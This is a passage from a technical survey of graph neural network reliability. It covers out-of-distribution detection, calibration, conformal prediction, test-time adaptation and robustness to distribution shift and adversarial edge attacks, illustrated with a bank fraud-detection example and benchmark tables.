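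A developer cannot detect the problem from the loss either. When Bao and colleagues let Matcha adjust the network's other weights as well as the neighbour weights, the clustering loss kept improving while accuracy rose and then fell. A developer who watched only the loss would have continued past the point of highest accuracy. Truong and colleagues advise tuning the number of update steps carefully, but this is hard without labels from the target graph.

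Matcha limits the damage from a bad update by changing very few parameters. Methods such as T3R restore the trained weights before each new test sample, so a bad update cannot affect the next sample. When a model adapts to a stream of samples without this reset, each update starts from the previous one, and errors can build up.

A small number of target labels would help more, especially for nodes whose predictions changed. Suppose an update changes 500 of 10,000 predictions. Accuracy can then change by at most 5 points, all from those 500 nodes. If experts check a random 50 of them and find that 10 predictions became correct and 30 became wrong, the update has lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and the developer should undo it. Where even 50 labels would take months to obtain, as with some kinds of fraud, the developer has to rely on accuracy estimates made without labels.

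## Knowing when a prediction should not be trusted (2021 to 2026)

A model that does badly on a new graph causes less harm if its users know which predictions to doubt. A bank can let its fraud detector decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to an analyst. Sorting the cases by the model's confidence can fail, because a GNN can be very confident about a kind of account that was absent from its training data.

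### Two kinds of 50–50 prediction

Suppose a model gives an account a 50% chance of being fraudulent. If the training data contains many similar accounts and half of them were fraudulent, the uncertainty is called aleatoric, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. If the training data contains no similar accounts, the uncertainty is called epistemic, and only this kind is a sign that the account is unfamiliar to the model.

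Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Posterior Network*, separated the two by counting evidence. Their model, GPN, works as follows:

1. Turn each node's own features into a short list of numbers.
2. For each class, estimate how common such numbers are among its training nodes, and convert the result into a pseudo-count, roughly the number of similar examples.
3. Spread the pseudo-counts along the links with personalised PageRank.
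4. Add 1 to each class's count, and divide by the total to get probabilities.

An account with pseudo-counts of 40 honest and 40 fraudulent gets a fraud probability of 41/82, or 50%. An account with no evidence also gets 50%, from 1/2, but its total count of 2, compared with 82, marks it as unfamiliar.

To test this, the researchers removed some classes from the training labels and checked whether the models could recognise nodes from those classes as unfamiliar. The scores are ROC-AUC, with unfamiliar nodes as the positive examples. Random guessing would score 50%.

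| ROC-AUC, left-out classes | Cora-ML | Amazon photo products | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five other methods | 83.2% | 88.5% | 72.4% |
| GPN, before spreading | 81.0% | 76.6% | 62.2% |
| GPN, after spreading | 86.3% | 92.0% | 74.8% |

Spreading helped because nodes from a left-out class tend to link to one another. It made detection worse when the researchers replaced the features of single nodes with strong random noise. On Cora-ML, GPN's counts detected every such node before spreading but scored only 56.5% afterwards, because evidence from ordinary neighbours hid the bad features.

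The same neighbours also helped GPN classify the noisy nodes. It got 81.5% of them right on Cora-ML, while no other method in the comparison exceeded 21%. A developer can therefore use the count before spreading to find corrupted records, and the count after spreading to decide whether the prediction is still usable.

GPN assumes that linked nodes have similar uncertainty, which may be false where homophily is low. Its guarantee also covers only extreme features, so a new scam that closely resembles honest behaviour could still get a high count.

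### Spreading an energy score

GPN requires a special model. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced GNNSafe, which works with any trained GNN classifier. It uses the logits $z_c$, the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities, to compute an energy for each node:

$$E = -\ln \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

Logits of 5 and 1 give an energy of −5.02, and logits of 1 and 0.5 give −1.47. Training tends to lower the energy of familiar nodes, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar one. GNNSafe then mixes each node's energy with the average over its neighbours:

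$$E_v^{(k)} = \alpha E_v^{(k-1)} + (1-\alpha)\, \frac{1}{|N(v)|} \sum_{u \in N(v)} E_u^{(k-1)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, an account's energy rises from −4 to −2.5 if its neighbours average −1. If the bank flags every account above −3, it will now flag this one because of its neighbours.

Adding 3 to every logit lowers the energy by 3 but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the confidence, unchanged. This is a weakness of energy because extreme features can produce extreme logits, which look like strong evidence. In Stadler and colleagues' noise test on Cora-ML, a GCN's energy score had a ROC-AUC of 0.3%, so noisy nodes almost always scored as more familiar than clean ones.

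Yang, Liang and colleagues argued in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2024) that such extreme scores also spoil the spreading step, because one node can distort the scores of all its neighbours. Their method, NodeSafe, adds two training penalties that keep the length and the sum of the logits similar across nodes. On Cora, they used a randomly generated graph as the unfamiliar data and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar nodes. GNNSafe then wrongly accepted 73.2% of the unfamiliar nodes, and NodeSafe 25.6%.

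A later retest, *What Information Matters?* (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026), did not always find the same advantage. It reported that NodeSafe accepted 50.2% of unfamiliar nodes on PubMed, compared with 37.7% for GNNSafe. Yang and colleagues had found NodeSafe better in all three of their PubMed tests.

Wang and colleagues' own method, TIDE, is designed to stop a model from relying on features alone or links alone. If an account's features look normal, a model that relies on them may miss its unusual links. TIDE trains three networks together, the first on both features and links, the second on features only, and the third on links only. Penalties discourage the networks from learning the same information, so the first network mainly learns how features and links fit together. TIDE uses only that network for detection.

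Two of the tests used naturally occurring shifts. On Twitch, the familiar data were a German-language network and the unfamiliar data were networks in other languages. On ogbn-arxiv, the models had to separate papers published before 2015 from those published after 2017.

| Method | Twitch, ROC-AUC | Twitch, unfamiliar nodes accepted | ogbn-arxiv, ROC-AUC | ogbn-arxiv, unfamiliar nodes accepted |
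|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy without spreading | 51.2% | 91.6% | 64.2% | 90.8% |
| GNNSafe | 66.8% | 76.2% | 71.1% | 87.0% |
| TIDE | 89.7% | 46.6% | 72.7% | 83.7% |
| GNNSafe, trained with unfamiliar examples | 95.4% | 33.6% | 74.8% | 77.4% |

The last row shows how much it can help to have examples of unfamiliar data. The Twitch examples came from an English-language network, which differs from the German one in much the same way as the test networks do. A bank will rarely have examples that resemble a new scam so closely.

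On ogbn-arxiv, even the best method accepted more than three quarters of the later papers. Part of the difficulty may come from the test, which counts a 2018 paper on an old topic as unfamiliar even if the model classifies it correctly. Detecting such a paper would not help a user who only wants to avoid errors.

Spreading the energy can also make detection worse. *Decoupled Graph Energy-based Model for Node Out-of-Distribution Detection on Heterophilic Graphs* (2025) tested it on graphs with low homophily, where it reduced the average ROC-AUC from 70.0% to about 56%. Similarly, a fraudster who deals mostly with honest customers would be harder to detect, because the customers' low energies would lower the fraudster's own.

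### Detecting unfamiliar graphs at test time

A developer can look for unfamiliar whole graphs, such as molecules, without the training data. *GOODAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) keeps the trained GNN fixed and learns a mask that selects part of each test graph's features and links. It labels every test graph "familiar" and searches for a compact part of the graph that supports that label. The search should work less well on unfamiliar graphs, so its remaining error serves as the detection score.

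GOODAT's ROC-AUC averaged 76.9% on ten pairs of datasets, ranging from 62.5% to 96.4%. In a related test on detecting anomalous graphs across 15 datasets, it had the best average rank but scored below 50% on two datasets.

Half the graphs in each of the ten main test sets were unfamiliar, which is far more than most users would meet. Suppose a detector flags 80% of unfamiliar graphs and 20% of familiar ones. If half of all graphs are unfamiliar, 80% of its flags are correct, but if only one in a hundred is unfamiliar, 4% of its flags are correct. GOODAT learns its mask from the test graphs themselves, so a different mix could also change its scores.

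### Classes absent from training

A detector can flag an account as unfamiliar, but the bank may also want to know whether the unfamiliar accounts form a new type. Open-set methods add an "unknown" class to the classifier, which is difficult because this class has no training examples.

In *Shift-Robust Node Classification via Graph Clustering Co-training*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues get examples by clustering the target graph. Their method, SRNC, looks for groups with high modularity, which is the share of links inside groups minus the share expected if the same nodes were linked at random. For example, if two triangles are joined by one link and each triangle is a group, six of the seven links are inside groups. The expected share is half, so the modularity is 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36.

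SRNC uses more clusters than there are known classes. It matches one cluster to each known class and treats nodes in the spare clusters as examples of the unknown class. A classifier trains on these nodes and the labelled source nodes. Training then alternates between the classifier and the clustering network so that each improves the other.

In the tests, Zhu and colleagues removed three classes from the training labels of Cora and Citeseer and one from those of PubMed. For nodes from the removed classes, they counted "unknown" as the correct prediction.

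| Accuracy | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier open-set method | 72.8% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| SRNC without clustering | 71.7% | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| SRNC | 77.4% | 70.7% | 69.1% |
| GCN trained with labels for the unknown class | 82.0% | 75.0% | 79.3% |

Clustering produced most of the gain. Without it, the method took its unknown examples from the classifier's least confident predictions and did no better than earlier methods on two of the graphs.

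These figures are probably optimistic for a real deployment. The researchers tuned all the methods on validation data that included nodes from the unknown class, which a bank facing a new scam would not have. SRNC also needs the two graphs to have similar homophily. If the new fraudsters link only to honest accounts rather than to one another, they may not form a cluster.

The spare clusters can help an expert decide which new classes to define, even when the clusters are imperfect. In a network of computer-science papers where about 70% belonged to none of the five labelled fields, SRNC found groups that seemed to cover computational mathematics and distributed systems, although some of the papers in them were clearly out of place.

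SRNC trains on the labelled source graph, so it does not suit a bank that has received only a trained model. That bank can still use energy scores to reject unfamiliar accounts if the supplier provides a threshold set on familiar data. It could then cluster the rejected accounts and have experts label a few in each cluster. It should do this before any test-time update that rewards confident predictions, because such an update could make the model confidently assign unfamiliar accounts to known classes.

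### Confidence that matches accuracy

Most errors occur on nodes that are at least partly familiar to the model. For these, a user needs the model to be well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 80 are correct, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are correct. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05.

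GNNs are often under-confident on familiar data, whereas image classifiers tend to be over-confident. For example, predictions that a GNN makes with 70% confidence might be right 80% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy varies with homophily and node degree.

The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number $T$. A value of $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a value below 1 raises it, while the predicted classes stay the same. Developers choose $T$ using labelled validation data, so the correction may be wrong for a graph that differs from those data.

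Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, worked out how wrong it would be on a CSBM with two equally common classes. The model averages each node's neighbours and turns the result into a single logit $t$. A positive $t$ means the positive class, with confidence

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

On the target graph, the logits follow a bell curve around $m$ for the positive class and around $-m$ for the negative class, both with variance $s^2$. For a node with a positive logit $t$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the prediction is correct:

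$$\frac{e^{-(t-m)^2/2s^2}}{e^{-(t-m)^2/2s^2} + e^{-(t+m)^2/2s^2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2mt/s^2}} = \sigma(\kappa t), \qquad \kappa = \frac{2m}{s^2}$$

The model's confidence is $\sigma(t)$, but its accuracy is $\sigma(\kappa t)$. It is over-confident if $\kappa$ is below 1 and under-confident if $\kappa$ is above 1. Dividing the logits by $T = 1/\kappa$ makes confidence and accuracy equal.

The next step is to find $\kappa$ from the graph. If a share $h$ of a node's neighbours belongs to its class, averaging multiplies the class signal by $2h - 1$. The variance comes from noisy features and from the random mix of classes among the neighbours. For a model that was calibrated on a source graph with homophily $h_S$, the result on a target graph with homophily $h_T$ is

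$$\kappa = \frac{(2h_T - 1)\,\big(1 + 4h_S(1-h_S)\rho\big)}{(2h_S - 1)\,\big(1 + 4h_T(1-h_T)\rho\big)}$$

where $\rho$ is the strength of the feature signal relative to the noise. With $h_S = 0.8$ and $\rho = 1$, the formula gives:

| Target homophily | κ | Right temperature | True accuracy of predictions made with 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 97% |
| 0.8 (no shift) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |
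| 0.7 | 0.59 | 1.68 | 79% |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 3.59 | 65% |

$\kappa$ is negative when homophily is below 0.5. The model is then wrong more often than right, and its most confident predictions are wrong most often, so no positive temperature can calibrate it. Extra feature noise, by contrast, always makes the model over-confident.

The degree cancels out of $\kappa$ only if it is the same in both graphs, although Bahi describes $\kappa$ as independent of degree. The variance $s^2$ is proportional to $1/d$, so halving the degree halves $\kappa$, and predictions made with 90% confidence would then be right only 75% of the time. For the same reason, one temperature cannot be exactly right for nodes of different degrees. Bahi's proof that a single temperature is the best choice applies only when $\kappa$ is the same for every node.

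In simulations with varying homophily and noise, the predicted temperatures correlated at 0.99 with the best ones. Bahi then ran tests on five benchmark graphs with noise added to their features. The GNN features were more complex than in the proof, and some graphs had more than two classes.

| ECE | Homophily | Uncorrected | Temperature from target labels | Temperature from source labels | STAC, no target labels |
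|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.022 | 0.206 | 0.200 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.38 | 0.085 | 0.024 | 0.075 | 0.432 |
| Tolokers | 0.59 | 0.132 | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.168 |
| Minesweeper | 0.68 | 0.123 | 0.020 | 0.072 | 0.128 |
| Questions | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.028 |

A single temperature chosen with target labels gave an ECE of at most 0.024 on every graph. It also worked when Bahi randomly rewired links instead of adding noise. This is good evidence that a single temperature can correct most of the miscalibration from a fairly uniform shift. Adjusting the temperature does not make the model more accurate, and only 38% of its predictions on Amazon-ratings were correct.

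STAC, Bahi's method for choosing the temperature without target labels, gave worse calibration than no correction on all five graphs. The old temperature from the source graph was better on four of them.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

STAC fails because it has to guess the model's accuracy on the target graph. It chooses the temperature that makes the average confidence equal to that guess, which is the lower of two estimates:

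- the share of predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold carried over from the source graph
- how often the model's predictions agree when STAC slightly changes the features and links

On Amazon-ratings, the estimated accuracy was 81% and the true accuracy was 38%. STAC therefore raised the average confidence to about 81%, and the 43-point gap between confidence and accuracy accounts for almost all of the ECE of 0.432. Both estimates can fail when a model is consistently wrong. If a model has learned to treat night-time transfers as fraud, it may label honest shift workers as fraudsters with high confidence, and small changes to the graph will not alter those predictions.

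The estimates were more useful on artificial graphs. With extra feature noise, STAC reduced a GCN's ECE from 0.203 to 0.100, while a temperature fitted to target labels reduced it to 0.024.

GNNEvaluator, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from examples to estimate a GNN's accuracy. It makes many altered copies of a labelled graph, measures the GNN's accuracy on each, and trains a second network to predict that accuracy from how the copy differs from the training graph. Unlike STAC's threshold, this method can account for links. But the developer has to prepare it while labelled data are available, and it should work only if the real shift resembles the alterations.

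A modest number of target labels would help, as with test-time updates. If experts check 100 randomly chosen predictions, the measured accuracy will usually be within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy, or within 5 if they check 400. Both margins are far smaller than the 43-point error on Amazon-ratings.

### Sets that contain the true class

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This works even if the model is uncalibrated or inaccurate, although a poor model will produce large sets. Bojchevski's *Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* describes the procedure in three steps: define a score for each possible label, find a threshold on labelled calibration data, and output every label that scores at or above it.

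Suppose a bank sorts accounts into honest, hijacked and fake, and uses the model's probability for a label as its score. On nine calibration accounts, the true labels have these scores:

0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95

The bank wants sets that contain the true label at least 80% of the time. If a new account is like the other nine, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The score then has a 20% chance of being one of the two lowest, which would put it below the second-lowest calibration score, 0.35, so the bank uses 0.35 as the threshold. An account with probabilities of 0.55 for honest, 0.38 for hijacked and 0.07 for fake gets the set {honest, hijacked}. An account with a probability of 0.90 for honest gets {honest}.

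The coverage guarantee holds only on average over all accounts. If 1% of accounts are fraudulent, a bank could reach 90% coverage even if every fraudulent account had a prediction set that left out the true label. Setting a separate threshold for each class would prevent this, but the bank would need enough confirmed cases of each kind of fraud.

Graphs can also help to make the sets smaller. DAPS, a method that Bojchevski developed with Zargarbashi and others, mixes a node's score for each label with its neighbours' scores for the same label:

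$$\hat{s}(v, y) = (1 - \lambda)\, s(v, y) + \frac{\lambda}{|N(v)|} \sum_{u \in N(v)} s(u, y)$$

If the neighbours of the account above have an average score of 0.04 for "hijacked", setting $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers the account's score for that label from 0.38 to 0.21. The bank also has to recompute the threshold from mixed scores. DAPS gives smaller sets when homophily is high. Huang and colleagues' 2023 conformalized GNN also uses the links. According to Bahi, it can be added to any trained GNN and provably reaches the chosen coverage rate.

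### How new nodes and shifts break the guarantee

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration and test nodes is equally likely. This can hold in the transductive setting even though nodes in a graph depend on each other, because the model runs once on the full graph and its output does not depend on how the nodes are numbered. If the calibration nodes are a random sample of the labelled and test nodes together, the calibration and test scores are exchangeable.

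This no longer holds when nodes arrive over time. Suppose the bank sets its threshold in January and uses it in June. By then, new accounts have added links and changed the averages that the GNN computes, so the January scores are not comparable with the June ones. This can happen even when the new accounts are of exactly the same kind as the old ones.

One remedy is to recompute the calibration scores on the June graph and set a new threshold. Bojchevski notes that this restores the guarantee if the nodes are equally likely to arrive in any order, but that graphs with this property are either dense or empty. Most real networks are sparse. If a sparse graph is modeled as links arriving in random order, the method also has to weight nodes by how often they appear.

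Recomputing the threshold does not remove the effect of a real change in behaviour. If a new scam lowers the true label's score below 0.35 for 40% of accounts, coverage falls from 80% to 60%. The sets may look the same, so the bank would need new labels to notice the drop.

### Keeping coverage under attack

An attacker can also lower the true label's score after calibration. Robust conformal methods apply randomized smoothing to the scores, then calculate how far a limited perturbation could have moved the average score. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\nu$ and a feature change of size at most $r$, the score before the attack was at most

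$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar{s}) + \frac{r}{\nu}\Big)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score after the attack and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the threshold, which the bank now sets using smoothed scores, is again 0.35, and $r/\nu$ is 0.5. A label with an average score of 0.20 could have had 0.37 before the attack, so it has to be in the set. A label with 0.07 could have had at most 0.16, so the bank can leave it out. The cost of the protection is larger sets.

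The early methods also needed very many random copies of each input. BinCP reduced this to about 150 by recording only whether each copy's score exceeds a threshold. RCP1 needs one copy per input and, according to Bojchevski, gives prediction sets about as large as BinCP's with 120 copies. He does not name a dataset for this comparison, so it is better evidence of the saving in computation than of how large the sets would be for a GNN.

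## One model against both hazards (2024 to 2026)

A bank that buys an online lender needs a fraud detector that works on the lender's customers even if some of the lender's records are wrong or forged. Most of the methods described so far protect against only one of these hazards, either the change in customers or the bad records. Whether one model can handle both depends partly on whether protecting against one helps or harms protection against the other.

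Adversarial training can help a model do well on unseen graphs. *EdgeMask-DG* (2026) uses it for this purpose, training a classifier against a second network that hides the links whose removal does the most harm. Because the classifier cannot depend on a few links, it has to learn more general patterns. The method set new best results on several benchmarks, and it needed the adversarial part to do so.

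### A signal that is both useful and fragile

The two aims conflict if a new graph requires a signal that perturbations easily disturb. Guo, Spitzel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing GNNs with Tokenized Mixture of Experts*, proved this for a simple family of models. They split the node features $X$ into a smooth part $X_L$, which a node shares with its neighbours, and a remainder $X_H$, which records how the node differs from them. Each model in the family computes

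$$f(G, X) = h(X_L + \eta X_H)$$

Here $h$ turns the result into a prediction, and $\eta$ sets how much the remainder counts. Training fixes $\eta$, so it is the same for every graph.

In the example of the four accounts, if the smooth part is the average over an account and its neighbours, fraudster D's 10 transfers split into a smooth part of 6.5 and a remainder of 3.5. The model receives only the 6.5 when $\eta = 0$ and all 10 when $\eta = 1$. A fraudster surrounded by honest customers stands out mainly in the remainder, so a model with a small $\eta$ may miss the fraudster.

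The theorem assumes that:

- perturbations change only the remainder, by at most $\rho$, and leave the links alone
- the output of $h$ changes by at most $L_h$ per unit of change in its input
- the error on the training data cannot fall below a bound that decreases as $\eta$ rises, and this bound is too high at $\eta = 0$
- a bound of the same kind applies to at least one shifted graph.

A perturbation can then change the output by at most $L_h \eta \rho$. If the developer requires this to be no more than $\varepsilon$, the largest allowed value of $\eta$ is

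$$\eta_{\max} = \frac{\varepsilon}{L_h\, \rho}$$

The error on the worst shifted graph therefore cannot fall below that graph's bound at $\eta_{\max}$. If $L_h = 1$, $\rho = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, then $\eta_{\max} = 0.25$. With a bound of $0.4(1 - \eta)$ on the shifted graph, the error there is at least 0.30. A looser limit of $\varepsilon = 1.8$ lowers this minimum to 0.04. If fitting the training data well requires $\eta$ to be at least 0.3, no model in the family can meet the stricter limit.

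Guo and colleagues state that the result holds for this one family and does not prove impossibility for all fixed GNNs. The result also depends heavily on its assumptions, including that some shifted graph needs the fragile signal. On a citation network where the remainder is mostly noise, a small $\eta$ could help against both hazards.

The proof assumes that links stay fixed, and its conclusion can reverse when they change. If D pays A, D's smooth part falls from 6.5 to 4.67 and its remainder rises from 3.5 to 5.33. D's value stays at 10 in a model with $\eta = 1$ but falls by 1.83 in a model with $\eta = 0$, so the model that relies more on the remainder is more stable in this case.

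### Routing nodes among experts

The researchers' own model, STEM-GNN, avoids using one fixed rule for every node. It has three main parts:

1. Three "experts" offer different ways to process a node's neighbourhood, and a router gives each node its own mix of them.
2. A codebook holds 128 tokens, which are fixed lists of numbers. The model replaces each node's representation with the nearest token.
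3. The output layer has a penalty on large weights, which limits how much a change of token can alter the prediction.

Replacing each representation with its nearest token removes the effect of small disturbances. If two tokens have the values 0 and 10, a representation of 3 becomes 0, and it still does after any change smaller than 2. In general, the token stays the same if the representation moves by less than half the difference between its distances to the nearest and second-nearest tokens.

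The router is a new weak point. On a shifted graph it may choose the wrong expert, and a perturbation can change the choice of expert as well as the expert's input. For a simplified router that picks one expert per input, the researchers proved that

$$\text{worst shifted error} \leq \beta_{\text{cov}} + L_{\max} \cdot \max_e\, \delta_{\text{sel}}(e)$$

Here $\beta_{\text{cov}}$ is the worst error across environments if each uses its best expert, $\delta_{\text{sel}}(e)$ is the share of inputs in environment $e$ that go to a different expert, and $L_{\max}$ is the largest possible error on one input. If these are 0.10, 15% and 1, the error is at most 0.25. Adding experts can lower the first term, but it may make it harder to choose the right expert.

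The main test used Cora, PubMed and WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles on computer science. The shifted nodes were those whose features least resembled their neighbours'. For the perturbation test, the researchers set 20% to 80% of the feature values to zero and averaged the results.

| Accuracy | Cora | PubMed | WikiCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, STEM-GNN | 87.3% | 90.1% | 85.6% |
| Clean, best of five other methods | 86.6% | 89.5% | 85.4% |
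| Features removed, STEM-GNN | 85.9% | 86.3% | 83.9% |
| Features removed, best of five other methods | 84.1% | 86.5% | 82.4% |
| Worst shifted group, STEM-GNN | 78.5% | 84.8% | 79.0% |
| Worst shifted group, best of five other methods | 79.1% | 85.9% | 80.8% |

STEM-GNN had the best average of the three scores on every graph, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. But the theorem is about the worst shifted group, and on that group another method did better on all three graphs.

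The experiments also show little sign of the conflict between stability and generalisation that motivated the design. Removing the penalty on the output layer lowered accuracy on the shifted nodes by 0.2 to 1.2 points, when it should have raised accuracy if stability reduced generalisation. This does not directly test the theorem, because STEM-GNN does not belong to the family in the proof.

The tokens had a clearer drawback. On a knowledge graph with 237 relation types, STEM-GNN was 90.3% accurate with them and 92.4% without. All the study's perturbations were random, so the results do not show how well the model would withstand an attacker, who could try to mislead the router.

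### Twelve methods under the same stresses

Several of the same researchers built GRL-Safety, the benchmark that Guo and colleagues released in May 2026. It compares twelve methods, but not STEM-GNN, on 25 datasets, including citation networks, online shops, knowledge graphs and molecules. Two of the methods use only links, three are ordinary GNNs, two learn from unlabelled graphs, and five are graph foundation models.

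The table gives results for five of the methods, averaged over four node-classification graphs. The clean accuracies are approximate.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Points lost, strong feature noise | Points lost, half the edges deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network | 75% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| GIT (foundation model) | 74% | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| UniGraph2 (foundation model) | 71% | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| OFA (foundation model) | 70% | 12.0 | 5.9 |
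| DeepWalk (links only) | 60% | not applicable | 9.6 |

The graph attention network and GIT were about equally accurate on clean graphs, but GIT lost seven times as much accuracy under feature noise. A developer who compared them only on clean graphs would miss this difference.

Methods that resisted one hazard did not always resist the other. OFA lost 12 points under feature noise, but when the methods were trained on papers up to 2010 and used to classify papers from 2017 onwards, it lost 9.6 points, the smallest loss of any method.

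Results for a single method also varied between graphs. When the test moved from high-degree to low-degree nodes, the foundation model GFT lost 1.4 points on PubMed and 17.9 on ogbn-arxiv. GraphSAGE gained 2.9 points on a network of Amazon products.

For molecules, the benchmark compared a random split of the data with a split by scaffold, the core ring structure of a molecule. In the second split, the test molecules have scaffolds that are absent from training. These are results for BACE, where the task is to predict whether a molecule blocks an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease:

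| ROC-AUC on BACE | Random split | New scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| BGRL | 85.3% | 61.7% |
| OFA | 84.0% | 66.6% |
| GraphSAGE | 66.7% | 56.9% |
| Graph attention network | 62.9% | 48.1% |

GraphSAGE's score dropped the least, but OFA scored highest on new scaffolds. Ranking methods by the size of the drop can therefore favour one that scored poorly from the start. On Tox21, a set of toxicity tests, all ten methods lost between 5.4 and 7.5 points.

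Guo and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy does not reliably predict behaviour under stress. This is well supported for how far a method's score drops, but clean accuracy can still help predict the score it ends up with. On BACE, the five methods with the best scores on the random split averaged 60.8% on new scaffolds, and the other five averaged 53.6%.

The methods also differed on the other three axes. When the researchers cut the training examples for Cora's rarer classes to a tenth of the largest class, DeepWalk found 85% of the nodes in common classes but only 7% in rare ones. LLaGA, a foundation model built on a language model, also found 85% in common classes, but 54% in rare ones. On the fairness axis, GFT was 14.6 points more accurate for high-degree nodes than for low-degree nodes on WikiCS, but only 3.6 points more accurate on a network of photo products. On the interpretation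 axis, GFT was the best of eight methods at identifying links that affected its predictions.

GRL-Safety leaves out adaptive attacks and calibration. It also alters edges only by deleting them, whereas many of the most damaging attacks add edges, so its results are more informative about missing edges than about forged ones.

### Label errors compared with shift

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure*, compared how wrong training labels and a shift in node features affect GNNs. They generated artificial graphs, with 500 nodes for training and 200 for the shifted test, and had GNNs predict a number for each node. A small GCN's mean squared error rose only from 3.49 to 3.65 with large random errors in 30% of the training labels, and reached 5.02 with errors in half of them. A feature shift of about five standard deviations raised the same kind of GCN's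 error from 2.77 to 691. Across four models, the shift multiplied the error by 48 to 316.

These ratios exaggerate the difference. The correct answer for each node was a weighted sum of its six features, with weights between 1 and 2. If every feature rises by five standard deviations, the correct answers rise by about 45. Always guessing the old average would give a squared error of about 14 before the shift and 2,000 after it, about 145 times as much. The correlation between predictions and correct answers is a better measure, because a constant offset doesn't affect it. It fell from 0.81 to 0.18 for the small GCN, so the shift still did serious damage.

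The study still does not show that shift is generally worse than label noise. It tested only one level of shift, an extreme one, and its label errors averaged zero, so many cancelled out. One-sided errors, such as unreported fraud, would not cancel out in this way. Yan and colleagues recommend monitoring inputs for drift, which would work well here because a simple check of the feature averages would reveal a shift this large.

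### Treating an attack as a kind of shift

If an attack is just another change in the data distribution, one method might handle both hazards. Li, Liu and colleagues presented an early version of this idea in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense From a Data Distribution Perspective*. They found that attacks make nearly all their changes near the training nodes. On Cora, a 5% budget is enough to change about one link for each of the roughly 271 nodes in a typical training set. These changes create a distribution shift between the training nodes and the test nodes.

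Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, applied the idea to single links. Their defence, GOOD-AT, treats forged links as unfamiliar data and learns to detect them:

1. Train a GCN on the clean graph.
2. Attack it several times with PGD, which gives a different set of forged links each time.
3. For each set, train a small network to tell forged links from original ones, using the features and representations of the nodes at both ends.
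4. At test time, delete every link that any of these detectors flags, then run the GCN.

Detectors of unfamiliar data usually lack realistic examples to learn from, but here the developer can generate as many as needed. Deleting every link that any one detector flags may remove genuine links. If ten detectors each independently flagged 1% of genuine links, the defence would delete nearly 10% of them.

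Li and colleagues also attacked their own defence. One attack used only forged links that the detectors missed, and another penalised links that the detectors were likely to flag. Both weakened the defence, but they also became much less effective, even against an undefended GCN. The researchers suggest that the links that do the most damage are generally also the easiest to detect.

The trade-off may not be general. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) describes attacks that insert new nodes and do effective damage while keeping homophily close to its original level. An attack on a few chosen nodes may also barely change the distribution. If a fraudster hides five accounts in a network of 10,000, all five escape detection, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points.

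A more basic difficulty is that attack and shift can require opposite responses. If the lender's honest customers often pay strangers, those payments are a real feature of the new graph, and the model should learn from them. A detector trained on the bank's own links might flag them as forged and delete them. Deleting them would be right if fraudsters had made the payments to mislead the model. Without labels, the two cases can look the same.

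Attacks can still be useful for creating test shifts. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Attack-caused Structural Distribution Shift in Graph Anomaly Detection*, used an attack to give the training and test data different levels of homophily. Their method for finding anomalous nodes became more accurate and more robust under these conditions.

### Adapting to a target graph that is itself damaged

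The most direct test of protection against both hazards is to adapt a model to a new graph that contains errors or forged links. Some studies of graph foundation models come close to this. *Multi-Domain Graph Foundation Models* (2025) randomly added and deleted links in every domain, including the target, and found that its model, MDGFM, remained robust. Of two competing methods, one was more robust on target graphs with high homophily and the other on those with low homophily.

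*SA²GFM* (2025) reports that its model was on average 5.1% more accurate than MDGFM when transferring between domains under noise and attacks. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) presents a method that learns to clean graphs in one domain and then uses what it learned to clean graphs in another. It had the best accuracy in 22 of 28 tests on attacked graphs, and it still did well when trained only on networks of product sales. On clean graphs, GCN-SVD and GNNGuard were slightly better.

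Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested adaptation on attacked graphs more directly in *Test-Time Adaptation of Graph Neural Networks under Distribution Shifts*. Their method, ProGTA, stores a typical representation of each class during training, as well as the mean and spread of all the representations. On the target graph, it compares each node with the stored class representations and updates the GNN so that the new representations resemble those from training. ProGTA raised a GCN's accuracy from 38.6% to 43.3% on ogbn-arxiv with a shift over time.

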